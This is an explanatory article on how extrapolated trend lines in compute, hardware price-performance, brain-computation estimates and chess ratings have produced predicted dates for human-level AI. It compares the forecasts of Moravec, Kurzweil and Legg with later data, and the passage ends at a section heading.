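# The trend lines behind AI forecasts and how the choice of trend changed the predictions

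## How a trend line becomes a predicted date

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures how fast a quantity has grown over a number of years and assumes that it will keep growing in the same way. To get a date, the forecaster also chooses a threshold, the level of the quantity at which some event should happen. The predicted date is the point where the extended line crosses the threshold. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have extrapolated the speed of computers, the computation used to train models, test scores and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. For example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report gave a median date of about 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people), according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and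 colleagues, 2026).

That review, by Sarma and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, considers extrapolation alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. They like that extrapolation starts from observable data, but they see two weaknesses. It assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and nobody is sure how measurable quantities relate to general intelligence.

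A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If developers learn to reach the same performance with half the computation, each FLOP counts as two of the old ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that whoever calculates effective compute has to choose a particular measure of performance.

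### The arithmetic

Suppose a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year. After *t* years it stands at its present level times that factor to the power *t*. Set this equal to the threshold, take logarithms, and the waiting time drops out:

$$\text{years to go} = \frac{\log(\text{threshold} / \text{present level})}{\log(\text{yearly growth factor})}$$

The numerator is the size of the gap, and the denominator is how fast the quantity grows. The logarithms can have any base, as long as both have the same one. Multiplying the number of doublings in the gap by the time the quantity takes to double (the doubling time) gives the same answer.

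Suppose a forecaster believes that an AI system will be able to run a small company once developers train one with 1,000 times the compute of today's largest model. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so getting there takes about 10 years if training compute doubles every year, or about 5 if it quadruples every year.

Suppose the job needs 10,000 times today's compute, rather than the 1,000 times the forecaster assumed. The extra factor of ten (one order of magnitude) takes another 3.3 doublings, which makes the predicted date 3.3 years later at the slower rate and 1.7 years later at the faster one.

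| Gap to the threshold | Years at 2x a year | Years at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 10.0 |

An error in the threshold shifts the predicted date by a fixed number of years. If growth is 2x a year, setting the threshold ten times too low makes the prediction 3.3 years too early, whether the event is five years away or fifty. An error in the present level has the same effect, because the formula uses only the ratio of the threshold to the present level. An error in the growth rate scales the whole wait. If a forecaster assumes 2x a year and the true rate is 4x, a ten-year forecast will be five years too long and a fifty-year forecast twenty-five years too long.

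When growth is fast, a forecast can be close to the right date even if its threshold is far off. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found that the length of software task that leading models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months. The paper added that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, AI would be doing a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks in under a decade. By the formula, an error of that size moves the predicted date by just under two years at that pace. Kwa, West and colleagues were also more confident in the slope than in any one model's score, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises all the models' scores together and changes the slope little.

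A fixed error can still be large. If growth is 2x a year, a forecaster who is unsure of the threshold by six orders of magnitude has an uncertainty of about twenty years in the date.

The growth rate can also change after the forecaster has estimated it correctly. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length, and the resulting delay is worse for longer tasks, as one would expect from the table. (The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development enough to make up for the missing compute.)

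How large are these errors in practice? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, looked at the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They put themselves at one past date after another, extended the trend of the preceding five yearly changes, and compared the result with what came next. On a logarithmic scale the error of such a forecast has two parts:

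$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \text{the sum of the yearly shocks}$$

Here τ is the number of years ahead, μ the true yearly rate of change and μ̂ the forecaster's estimate of it. The first part is the error in the estimated rate multiplied by the number of years ahead, as in the invented example. The second is the random variation in each year, which accumulates. In their simplest model, the expected squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/*m*, where *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The τ²/*m* term comes from the error in the estimated rate, and it is the larger term when the forecast extends further ahead than the data go back. With ten years of data and a forecast twenty years ahead, it is twice as large as the τ term.

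The observed errors fitted this model well once it allowed for some correlation between one year's change and the next. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting hopeless. This is decent evidence for extrapolating a measured quantity, but the study dropped 13 of its original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have applied that filter.

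### Five choices

To turn a trend line into a predicted date, a forecaster has to choose the quantity, the data points, the fit window (the stretch of past data used to estimate the growth rate), the shape of the curve and the threshold. Two careful forecasters can make five defensible choices and still predict dates many years apart.

The quantity is easy to choose when the event is that quantity reaching a certain level. Holden Karnofsky's example, in *Are we trending toward transformative AI?* on Cold Takes, is forecasting when world population will reach 10 billion by extending the population trend. Transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, has no such series, so the forecaster must judge which stand-in is relevant. That choice can matter as much as any measurement. Suppose that in the invented example training compute doubles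 every year and better algorithms also double the value of each FLOP every year, so effective compute grows 4x a year. A forecaster who extends effective compute, and sets the threshold in the same units, expects the company-running system in five years. Extending raw training compute instead gives ten years.

The main choice about data points is whether to use all systems or only the largest and the record-setters. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of more than 100 notable models. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models of ordinary scale between 2010 and 2022, and 9.9 months for unusually large models from September 2015 on. Those rates multiply compute by about 4.3 and 2.3 a year, so a 1,000-fold increase would take 4.7 years at the first rate and 8.2 at the second. The argument for using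 the largest models is that they are the most likely to advance what AI can do. But there are few of them (16 in this paper, against 72 ordinary ones), and Sevilla and colleagues warned that outliers tend to dominate trends in record-setting models and that the apparently slower growth of the large ones might be noise.

Choosing which years of data to fit involves a similar trade-off. A long window gives a steadier slope but may include a period when the field worked differently, while a short one captures a recent change of pace but relies on few data points. Kwa and colleagues estimated, using data from 2019 to 2025, that AI would first complete month-long software tasks in about mid-2029. Using only data from 2024 and 2025 moved the likely date to 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in that estimate because it used only seven models.

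The predicted date also depends on the shape of the curve. The usual default is steady exponential growth, which the formula above assumes. Growth can also speed up, or follow an S-shape (a sigmoid), which starts out almost exactly like an exponential and later flattens towards a ceiling. The next table reuses the invented example, with a present level of 1, a threshold of 1,000 and growth that starts at or very near 2x a year in every row.

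| Shape of the curve | Level after 5 years | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 32 | 10.0 |
| S-shaped, ceiling at 2,000 | 31.5 | 11.0 |
| S-shaped, ceiling at 1,100 | 31.1 | 13.4 |
| S-shaped, ceiling at 900 | 30.9 | never |
| Hyperbolic (speed of growth proportional to level^1.1) | 70 | 7.2 |

After five years, the exponential and the S-curve that never reaches the threshold are about 3% apart, far less than the error in most measurements of AI. A good fit to past data therefore can't show which curve is right, and a forecaster who prefers the S-curve needs a reason from outside the data for where to put the ceiling. A ceiling well above the threshold hardly changes the date. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), a model with an S-shaped curve fits METR's data better than METR's exponential, but it has more parameters, and the paper acknowledges that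 this makes the comparison less than rigorous.

For a trend with an unknown ceiling, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) offers the rule of thumb that it will last about as long again as it already has. Dating the current run of AI progress from 2019 gives roughly another seven years, with a 22% chance that it stops within two. The rule assumes no knowledge of what limits the trend, so real knowledge about chips, money or data should override it. The observation that "all exponentials end" can't be used to predict a date, because it is true of every trend at every moment.

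The hyperbolic row assumes growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this example after 14.4 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a forecast of this kind in which world population would become infinite in November 2026. That date has passed, and the forecast was wrong. Growth can also accelerate without being hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, the quantity grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

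The threshold is often the weakest of the five. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, illustrates the problem with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It argues that perplexity makes a straight line on a graph, but nobody could have said in advance which perplexity corresponds to which strength at chess. If the threshold is uncertain within known bounds, the formula can be used to convert that uncertainty into a known number of years of uncertainty in the predicted date. This doesn't work if the forecaster cannot give bounds, or if the ability doesn't depend on the quantity being extrapolated.

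A forecast also needs to define the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates were opinions, not extrapolations, but they are 69 years apart for two events that sound alike, which is a reason to check how an event is worded before looking at its predicted date.

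### Three questions for each case

Each case below covers whether the quantity kept growing as forecast, whether it tracked what AI could do, and whether the predicted event came on time. Judging the forecasts by their dates alone would throw away most of the information.

A forecast can be right about the trend and wrong about the date. In the invented example, training compute might grow 2x a year for a decade, exactly as predicted, while the models get no better at running companies. The extrapolation would be correct, but training compute would have been a bad choice of quantity. Or developers might find much better algorithms and build the company-running system in year four. A forecaster who counted only training compute would then be wrong about the date, though perhaps right about the trend. Two errors can also cancel if growth is slower and the threshold is lower than forecast, so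 that the date comes out right by a coincidence that would not help with the next forecast.

A quantity can stop tracking ability once it becomes a target. Sarma and colleagues cite this problem, known as Goodhart's law. Developers who want a high benchmark score may improve the score more than the skill it is meant to measure.

The third question often can't be answered yet. A median of 2050 isn't wrong just because the event hasn't happened by December 2026, and even if the event came in 2030, that alone would not refute a forecast that gave some probability to the 2030s. The growth rates behind the forecast can already be checked against several more years of data.

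## Computer speed per dollar and the human brain

In the 1980s and 1990s, several forecasters tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when an affordable computer would match the human brain in operations per second. They extrapolated the trend in price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, until it reached an estimate of the brain's speed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used the same method to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took the idea from Kurzweil and arrived at a date of about 2028.

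### Moravec: from the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina because robot vision programs already did part of the same job. The retina sends its output down about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed before 2030.

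His threshold had already moved twice. The table follows his own account, given by Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| When | Operations per second | Method | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Counting switching events in the brain | A project costing billions, in about ten years |
| 1988 book, *Mind Children* | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | $10,000 computer, 2020 or 2030 |
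| 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | $1,000 computer, about 2030 |

Between 1988 and 1998 he multiplied the required speed by ten and divided the price by ten, so the forecast needed 100 times as much speed per dollar. The date barely moved because data from the 1990s showed the cost of computing falling faster than before. These changes roughly offset each other, so the date's stability is not much evidence that it is right.

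The predicted date also depended on the choice of growth rate. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He put the computers available to AI programs in 1998 at about 500 MIPS, which is 17.6 doublings short of his threshold. At those three rates, computers would reach the threshold in roughly 2033, 2024 and 2016. He wrote that the "present rate" pointed to the 2020s, but the newest rate on his chart pointed to the mid-2010s.

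He chose the $1,000 price on economic grounds. He estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the brain's computing power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to devote one to imitating a person when human labor was plentiful and cheap.

### Kurzweil: counting connections

Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2×10^16 calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in every connection. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match this in about 2020. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he repeated that date in one place and gave 2023 in another. By 2005 he had halved the threshold to 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book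 *The Singularity Is Near*, he kept the 2023 date and added that a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection would need about 10^19 calculations per second.

He could halve the threshold without moving the date because his curve was so steep. Kurzweil had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century and found that the growth rate was itself growing, with doublings every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. He fitted a double exponential, in which *S* is calculations per second for $1,000:

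$$\log_{10} S = 6 \times 3.4^{(\text{year}-1900)/100} - 11$$

The formula gives 2.5×10^9 for the year 2000 and 10^16 for 2023, when speed would be doubling every 11 months. It reaches even the 10^19 threshold in 2031. Kurzweil could fairly say that errors of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would shift his dates by only a few years, as long as the curve held.

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, later than his date for matching hardware, to allow time for the software. He placed the "singularity", a rupture in human history caused by machine intelligence, in about 2045. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the basis for that date in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the mid-2040s, the computing hardware produced each year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Yearly output would already equal the capacity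 of all human brains in the early 2030s, but Kurzweil didn't consider that profound enough. AI Impacts could find no reason for the billion-fold threshold, and it doesn't follow from the hardware trend or the brain estimate.

### Legg: about 2028

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, 2028 as the mean, and a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman, another writer on AI, objected that anyone so sure of an 18-year window needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed.

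Legg's approach only partly matches Moravec's and Kurzweil's. His chart showed the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer, not speed per dollar, and he set no brain threshold. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer and that the main question was the algorithms. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he traced his forecast to about 2001, when he read Kurzweil's 1999 book. He had expected computation and data to grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that could use more of both increasingly valuable. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he guessed that this would eventually lead to AGI. His threshold therefore concerned training, and he got from it to a particular year by judgement rather than calculation.

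In the post, Legg predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 FLOP per second by 2020. Japan's Fugaku led that year at a little over 4×10^17, and the American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022, so his decade-long forecast was about two years early.

Legg's AGI forecast is still unresolved in December 2026. He has kept the date but narrowed his definition to an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

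### Transistors, clock speed and price

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, though people often use the name for all progress in computers. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, put the doubling time at 12 months in the mid-1960s and revised it to about 24 months a decade later, according to Kurzweil's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). Clock speed (how many steps a chip takes per second) and price-performance (computer speed per dollar) are separate quantities.

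For decades the difference hardly mattered, because smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper, and used less power. Kurzweil reasoned in 2001 that computing power quadrupled every two years, because a chip had twice as many transistors and each switched twice as fast. According to *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, his 2005 book charted clock speed alongside processor performance and memory per dollar.

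Clock speed stopped rising around 2004 because faster chips ran too hot. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion steps per second that year and had about 125 million transistors. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers released in 2022, runs at only about 2.5 billion steps per second but has 76 billion transistors. That is about 600 times as many, a doubling roughly every two years, though part of the increase is because the newer chip is about five times as large.

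Chip designers used the extra transistors to do more operations at the same time. Legg explained in 2009 that a chip with a tenth of the clock speed and 100 times as many processing cores does far more work for the same energy, provided that the work can be split into many small parts. Graphics work and the arithmetic of neural networks can both be split this way.

Computer speed per dollar kept improving, but more slowly than Kurzweil's curve required. In *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*, AI Impacts measured how long graphics processors (GPUs) took to become ten times cheaper per unit of speed. It took about 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, and 5 years for 16-bit arithmetic on chips that can do a multiplication and an addition in one step. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of the research group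 Epoch AI, used data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found that speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or every 2.1 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used.

| Estimate | Doubling time in years | Years for a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 0.9 | 6 |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit, multiply and add in one step | 1.5 | 10 |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in machine learning | 2.1 | 14 |
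| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2.5 | 16 |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit | 3.0 | 20 |
| AI Impacts, 32-bit | 5.1 | 34 |

AI Impacts' fastest rate is more than three times its slowest, though both describe much the same kind of product over overlapping years. Part of the fast rate comes from circuits that chip makers added for low-precision multiplication. This is useful for neural networks and little else, so the added circuits make computing cheaper mainly for buyers who run neural networks.

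### Can a trend continue after its technology runs out?

Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that engineers expected chips to stop improving. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers published detailed reasons why progress would soon end. Progress sped up instead. Research laboratories already had solutions, and companies paid to develop them once they needed them. In 1996 he saw the same worries returning and expected the same result.

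Kurzweil made this into a general argument that each technology follows an S-curve, but another takes over as the curve flattens, so the overall trend continues. He counted five such technologies since 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

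The argument has a good record on whether growth will continue, but a poor one on how fast it will be and which technologies will replace which. Massively parallel silicon and less precise arithmetic kept prices falling, rather than Kurzweil's nanotubes or the quantum-interference devices Moravec had hoped for. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to be over by 2019 and price-performance growth to accelerate. Transistor counts were still rising after 2019, while price-performance growth slowed. A forecaster needs the slope of the trend to predict a date, but a chain of S-curves has no fixed slope, because the slope depends on when each new technology arrives and how good it is.

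A chart that covers many decades can hide a recent slowdown. In remarks collected on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil extends his price-performance series from a 1939 machine to a recent Nvidia chip and gets a 75-quadrillion-fold gain. That is about 56 doublings in some 85 years, or one every 18 months. This average is slower than the yearly doubling he was reporting in 2001, and it contains almost no information about the last 15 years.

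### Tests on other technologies

Two studies tested how accurate forecasts would have been if they had extended trends of this kind. Both made forecasts from past dates. Farmer and Lafond tested 53 technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used cost and production figures for 62 technologies, in series of 10 to 39 years. Its six forecasting formulas included a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed that law for aircraft in 1936.

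Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of most technologies grows exponentially, so time and cumulative production rise together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. If production stopped growing exponentially, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but would fall more slowly under Wright's.

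A formula that combined both laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Anyone who fits a more flexible curve to a short record, as Kurzweil did, risks the same problem.

In their data, the square root of the forecast error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 2.5% a year. For example, using data up to 2009, they expected solar electricity to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The likely error grows from a factor of two after 11 years to a factor of about five after 21.

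Nagy and colleagues drew a line through all the past data, which treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the trend. Farmer and Lafond kept the rest of the method but started each forecast from the latest data point, which treats a bad year as a permanent setback. Their forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods. For computers, this means starting from what hardware costs today, even if that cost has dropped below the old line.

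They also compared three ways of making electricity. The price of solar panels fell by a factor of more than 2,000 between 1956 and 2013, the price of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years, and nuclear power became two or three times more expensive. For several decades, experts forecast American nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three. A measured trend would have been a better guide to those costs than expert opinion.

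The studies support extending a cost curve for a decade or two, with wide error bars. This covers only the hardware half of Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, because the studies don't test whether any particular amount of computing power is enough to match the human brain.

### A 2022 graphics card against the thresholds

Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card cost $1,599 at launch, a little under $1,000 in 1998 or 2001 dollars. It can therefore stand in for the $1,000 computer in the forecasts, if we leave out the price of the rest of the machine. Nvidia's specifications list about 83 trillion FLOP per second for 32-bit numbers and about 165 trillion for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, the main operation in a neural network.

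| Threshold (operations per second) | Card at 32 bits | Card at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988: 10^13 | 8 times the threshold | 17 times |
| Moravec 1998: 10^14 | 0.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Kurzweil 2005: 10^16 | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| Kurzweil 2001: 2×10^16 | 1/240 | 1/120 |

Whether Moravec's 1998 forecast came true or narrowly failed depends on the numerical precision used to measure computer speed. Sixteen-bit precision seems to me a fair stand-in for rough neural signals, but his unit was the general-purpose instruction, and a graphics card reaches its top speed on only a few kinds of work. Either way, hardware was close to the threshold in 2022, well before 2030. Computers reached his 1988 threshold much earlier. Legg mentioned in 2009 that a desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards did about 10^13 FLOP per second, and such a machine cost far less than $10,000. Moravec had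 allowed until 2020 or 2030.

Moravec also set a threshold for memory. He thought that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes, and that computers would reach this at the same time as the brain's speed, because they had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. That trend did not last, and the RTX 4090 has only 24,000 megabytes, about 1/4,000 of Moravec's figure for the brain.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too high at both precisions. His formula gives about 5×10^15 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2022, which is 30 times the card's 16-bit speed. The formula had predicted the card's 16-bit speed for 2017, so the hardware was about five years behind his curve, and the gap was growing. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.5 years, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2038 and 2×10^16 in about 2040.

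His forecast would have been much closer if he had started from his own figure for 2000 and assumed a steady doubling every 18 months, the pace Moravec gave for the 1980s. That yields 6.5×10^13 in 2022, within about 30% of the card's 32-bit speed. This growth is faster than Epoch AI measured, probably because the comparison includes the move from ordinary processors to graphics cards. Legg had read of speed-ups of around 100 times from that move when training neural networks.

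### How many years the brain estimate is worth

The thresholds so far range from 10^13 to 2×10^16. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* and compared several ways of making the estimate. He gave most weight to counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and he thought each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, which he thought would probably cover learning too.

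Kurzweil had multiplied almost the same quantities. The main difference is that he assumed each connection performs 200 calculations per second, while Carlsmith assumed that each carries at most one signal per second and that modeling a signal might take up to 100 FLOP.

Carlsmith also re-examined Moravec's estimate for the retina, which does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it anticipates movement and adapts to the light. Based on neural networks that predict its output, the retina alone might need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though these networks may use more computation than necessary. The multiplier for scaling up to the whole brain ranges from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether it is based on volume, mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Anders Sandberg, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), had already questioned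 whether such a specialised piece of tissue could represent the rest of the brain. He counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex and got 10^16, 100 times Moravec's estimate for the whole brain. Moravec replied that the finished computation matters, not the number of switching events behind it.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. The next table starts from the card's 16-bit speed in 2022 and assumes a doubling every 2.5 years.

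| Threshold (FLOP per second) | Year a $1,000 card reaches it |
|---|---|
| 10^13, low end of Carlsmith's range | 2013 |
| 10^14, Moravec 1998 | 2021 |
| 10^15, more likely than not enough | 2029 |
| 10^16, Kurzweil 2005 | 2038 |
| 10^17, high end of the range | 2046 |
| 10^21, under 10% chance of needing more | 2079 |

The range from 10^13 to 10^17 for the brain's computing speed produces a 33-year range in the date when computers match it. At the yearly doubling of the late 1990s, the range would have been 13 years. The slowdown in hardware progress delayed Kurzweil's date and also increased how much uncertainty about the brain could shift the forecast.

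Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to match the brain's abilities, not the minimum needed. He compared this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge but not whether the next one could use fewer. If a better design than the brain's needed less computation, a forecast based on the brain would give too late a date, even if the neuroscience were perfect.

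### Hardware without the right software

One objection to forecasts based on hardware is that a fast computer still needs the right program. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that what AI lacked was theoretical breakthroughs. If he was right, hardware trends could not predict when human-level AI would arrive.

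Moravec replied that general computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers, short of money, used machines of about 1 MIPS throughout, and the field stagnated. Once their computers began doubling in speed every year, programs that read text, recognised speech and steered vehicles began to work. At 10 MIPS, text-reading programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. On this view, researchers discover the software when they have machines powerful enough to experiment on.

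In the same peer commentary, the economist Robin Hanson raised two objections to Moravec's argument. First, if computer speed determined how fast AI advanced, a funder could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Second, Moravec's examples all came from fields that other researchers had avoided because the work needed so much computing power. Those researchers chose problems that they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, where faster machines might not help.

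Moravec answered the funding point with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers whose computers double in speed every year reach human-level AI in year 20. If all but ten are dismissed and the savings go to hardware, the computers are fast enough in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He thereby conceded that the date depends on the number of experiments as well as on hardware. He also agreed that intelligence would need terabytes of knowledge, but still thought that computing power was what limited progress at the time.

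Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from copying the brain, with microscopic robots scanning it from inside by about 2030. His evidence was that brain scanning and modelling were improving exponentially. AI Impacts points out that he never estimated how many years this work would take or compared its progress with the hardware curve, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

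Later events favour Moravec's reply, though not his or Kurzweil's picture of how it would happen. The advances came from neural networks, an old idea that worked far better with much more computation and data. They extended to language, where the main obstacle had seemed to be a lack of knowledge. The networks learned that knowledge from text during training, and researchers did not have to understand the brain first. This is good evidence that computing power was a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that capability arrives when a $1,000 machine matches the brain. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 10^14 in the mid-2000s without running anything like a human mind.

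Most of the hardware forecasts estimated when a computer could run a system comparable to the human brain, and left out the hardware needed to train one. Carlsmith points out that developers need both, and that training means running the system a great many times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned from about five million games. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so a forecast that includes the computation for training also covers part of the software problem. In the Biological Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra used the brain estimates to make a forecast of this kind.

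In 1998, Moravec had already distinguished between the computer that trains a system and the one that runs it. He described factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would learn from large training sets and pass on the results to any number of cheap machines. But the date he gave was for the cheap machine. He assumed that nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars of computing on one artificial person, but a trained model can be copied a million times, which justifies a very expensive computer, and developers bought such computers. Training compute for ordinary notable models, in data from Sevilla and colleagues, doubled about five times as often as price-performance did in Epoch AI's data, so falling prices can account for only a small part of that growth.

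## Playing strength in chess and Go

To predict AI from hardware, a forecaster had to guess how much computing power a mind needs. Predicting when a computer would beat the world chess champion was easier, because the champion has a rating and computers can be rated on the same scale. Forecasters who extended the trend in computer ratings came within a few years of the right date in chess. In Go, the predicted date depends heavily on where the trend line starts.

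The Elo system rates players by their results against one another, and only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the points in their games, with a draw worth half a point, as the computer scientist Ed Felten explained in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

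### Search depth and chess ratings

A traditional chess program examines its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. Each further level multiplies the number of positions it must examine. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that a program must run six times as fast to look one level deeper. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra level added about 200 rating points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and fewer above that.

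A factor of six is 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of speed in that range added about 77 points. If speed doubled every 18 months to two years, faster hardware alone would have added 39 to 52 points a year. The best programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades, so hardware alone seems enough to account for the gain. Grace found it implausible that better software contributed nothing and estimated hardware's share at roughly half, though the evidence was noisy. Deeper search helped less above 2,000 points, and newer programs beat older ones on equal machines. One later version of Rybka was about 200 points stronger than the 2006 version on the same hardware.

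Exponential growth in speed therefore produced a roughly straight line in ratings. Felten took this as a sign that AI performance can grow more slowly than its inputs. Some readers objected that a steady gain in Elo is exponential growth in quality, and he agreed that a change of scale can turn any straight line into an exponential. The dispute doesn't affect the predicted date, because the program passes the champion in the same year on either scale.

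The rating scale has a ceiling because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player chooses a wrong move once in 100 and makes 50 moves a game. That player plays about half of its games without a mistake, so it scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent and is at most about 200 points weaker. Using research by Ken Regan on how often programs err, Felten put perfect play at about 3,600 and expected ratings to level off within a few years. The best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose from 3,529 in 2019 to 3,558 in July 2020, according to Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. That 29-point gain is consistent with a slowdown, but one year is weak evidence. The ceiling was too far above human champions to affect forecasts of when a computer would beat one.

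### The forecasts of a computer champion

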